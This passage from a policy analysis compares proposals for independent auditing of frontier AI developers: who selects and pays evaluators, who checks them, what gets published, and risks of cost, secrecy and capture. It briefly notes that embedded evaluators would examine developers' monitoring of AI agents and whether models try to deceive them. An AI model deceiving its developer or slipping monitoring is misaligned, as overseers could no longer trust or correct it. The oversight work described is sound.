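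Developers would keep paying auditors for now, but standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An audit's conclusions would expire automatically once the system had changed too much for them to remain valid.

Charnock and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* deals mostly with access. It proposes placing evaluators inside the developer's offices, with the same access as employees who do similar work. They would examine how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are trying to deceive it. In the two trials so far, both small, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and a team from METR and Redwood Research spent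 six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, without being able to query the model involved.

Under this proposal, evaluators would work continuously and could take a serious problem to the board, and eventually to a government body, if the developer ignored it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if findings do not affect decisions. Apollo has staff embedded at OpenAI, so it would benefit if the practice spread.

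The paper by Kalkar and colleagues has the most complete proposal for paying evaluators. A law would require companies to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators.

1. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work.
2. Qualified IVOs bid by submitting a test plan. A committee first rejects those without the necessary skills or security, and compares prices only among the rest.
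3. If several IVOs qualify, the administrator rotates the work or holds a competition. The company can object to a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but cannot pick a replacement.
4. The fund pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection, whatever the findings.
5. The oversight body later inspects a mixture of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations. An IVO that drew unsupported conclusions must repeat the work at its own expense.

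Suppose such a fund needs $60 million a year and one developer's share is a third. The developer pays $20 million whether the evaluators find its models safe or dangerous, and it can't direct any of the money to an evaluator it likes. It could still lobby for a smaller fund, so the fees would need a legal basis. Koivula and Tlaie proposed an earlier version in which developers would pool money voluntarily and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would start the fund. This would be quicker, but the developers could stop contributing.

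The three designs differ most on publication. Charnock and colleagues would give the public a detailed report with only narrowly defined secrets removed. Brundage would allow auditors and companies to publish a summarised or redacted version. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a standard statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. Their plan has the strongest payment safeguards but gives outsiders the least to check. A combined design could have a fund assign evaluators, who would then publish detailed reports.

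Each group also has something to gain. Brundage leads AVERI, an auditing institute that has received donations from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder. Two people from that company are among the many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that governments clarify insurance cover for AI risks. Two of the four people who wrote the IVO paper run a project that develops methods for testing AI in everyday use, work they want IVOs to do more of. These interests justify examining the recommendations closely, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

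In the table, "open" means that the rule, or published descriptions of it, leave the point unsettled.

| Rule or proposal | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who checks the evaluator? | Who may publish? | What is disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Open | Open, but the developer may not control the evaluator's finances | Nobody | The evaluator | Conflicts of interest, current jobs, competitors' stakes |
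| EU code of practice | The developer | Open | The AI Office can question the choice | The evaluator, within its confidentiality terms | To the AI Office: why the developer chose this evaluator, or none |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Open | The Commission | Open | Open |
| SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | Open | Nobody | The developer, in summary | How far outsiders took part |
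| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | No named body | Open | The developer's approach to using third parties |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer, under standard terms | The developer for now | An "auditor of auditors" | Auditor and developer, with redactions | Financial ties, scope, level of assurance |
| *Embedded Assessments* | Open; the developer hosts | Open | Open | The evaluator, after narrow redactions | Findings, limits, redactions that matter |
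| IVO paper | A fund administrator | Companies, through a compulsory fund | The oversight body | A short public statement; the full report is restricted | Scope, result, limitations |

### A developer's proposal

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier laboratories in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is unclear from published summaries who would choose or pay the evaluators, so the table omits the plan.

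Amodei has self-interested reasons both to support and to oppose compulsory testing. Anthropic had already committed to hosting evaluators, and a law would put the same burden on its competitors. Compulsory testing also costs a large developer less, relative to its income, than a small one. But the government could use the new power to stop Anthropic's own training.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress in October. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even an entirely independent evaluator could still have no power over more common harms, because they fall below a threshold that a developer helped to set.

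### Cost, secrecy, skills and capture

For the largest companies, cost is the easiest objection to answer. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest developer subject to SB 53's main duties. Staff time may be a bigger burden, since answering an evaluator's questions takes engineers away from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce that burden. Kalkar and colleagues argue that those who profit from a risky product should pay to have it checked, as American drug companies do through fees to the FDA. Charging smaller firms lower fees could protect them.

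Developers have a stronger case on secrecy, because an evaluator in their offices may come across plans unrelated to the assessment. Developers could vet and supervise evaluators, keep them away from other work, limit what they take off site and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues would add a neutral arbitrator for disputes over access. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could no longer get a favorable result by withholding documents. But they concede that nobody has established how much protection trade secrets need during an evaluation.

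None of the replies fully deals with the shortage of evaluators. AVERI was raising money for a staff of only 14. If a law required hundreds of audits next year, inexperienced firms would probably do many of them badly. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in the duties, pay for training from the common fund and let specialists work together under one responsible organisation. They would also test evaluators' skills, sometimes by slipping a simulated case into routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. This would take years, and simulated cases require someone to know the right answer, but no validated method exists for many questions about AI safety.

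The scarcity also affects independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about risk, so choosing evaluators at random would remove the financial incentive to please a developer but not their shared assumptions.

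Under Connecticut's pilot, a company whose system passes an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient assessment more valuable to them. The federal draft would protect the IVOs themselves from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless evaluator would have less to fear. It would also give most of the licensing to CAISI, the industry's main contact in the US government.

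Kalkar and colleagues propose separate bodies to write the rules, test the systems, license the testers and handle the money, to reduce the risk of capture. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. A single body is simpler to set up, but a developer that gained influence over it would affect both who may test and who gets paid.

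Leading developers and the Trump administration have instead backed a voluntary accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that its provision for independent assessments has a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who can do this work could bring it customers. It is still a good question, because voluntary arrangements let companies choose an assessor they find agreeable.

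### Tests of other companies' models

Almost all of these rules concern a developer and its own models. They would have placed no duty on CrowdStrike, Booz Allen or Hirundo when those firms tested Chinese models and published the results. The firms needed no licence and did not have to let anyone inspect their data.

A security vendor that voluntarily adopted AEF-1 would easily pass its main test of independence. DeepSeek, for example, plainly did not control CrowdStrike. But the vendor has an interest in selling protection to the model's users, and only the general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest would be likely to reveal it.

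The ban on selling repairs proposed by Kalkar and colleagues has a similar gap. It would stop an IVO from selling services to the company it evaluates. Read literally, it would not cover Hirundo, which evaluated Alibaba's model and offers altered models to other companies.

The proposal could still help buyers, because it also covers companies that use AI models made by others. If a bank wanted to write software with Qwen3-Coder, an assigned IVO could test the model on the bank's own tasks. The bank would then have evidence from an evaluator that doesn't sell fixes for the problems it finds.

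The Commission could also use Article 92 to have independent experts repeat a vendor's test of a model sold in Europe. But that power is meant for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, and a somewhat higher rate of flaws in code for Tibetan customers might not be grounds for either.
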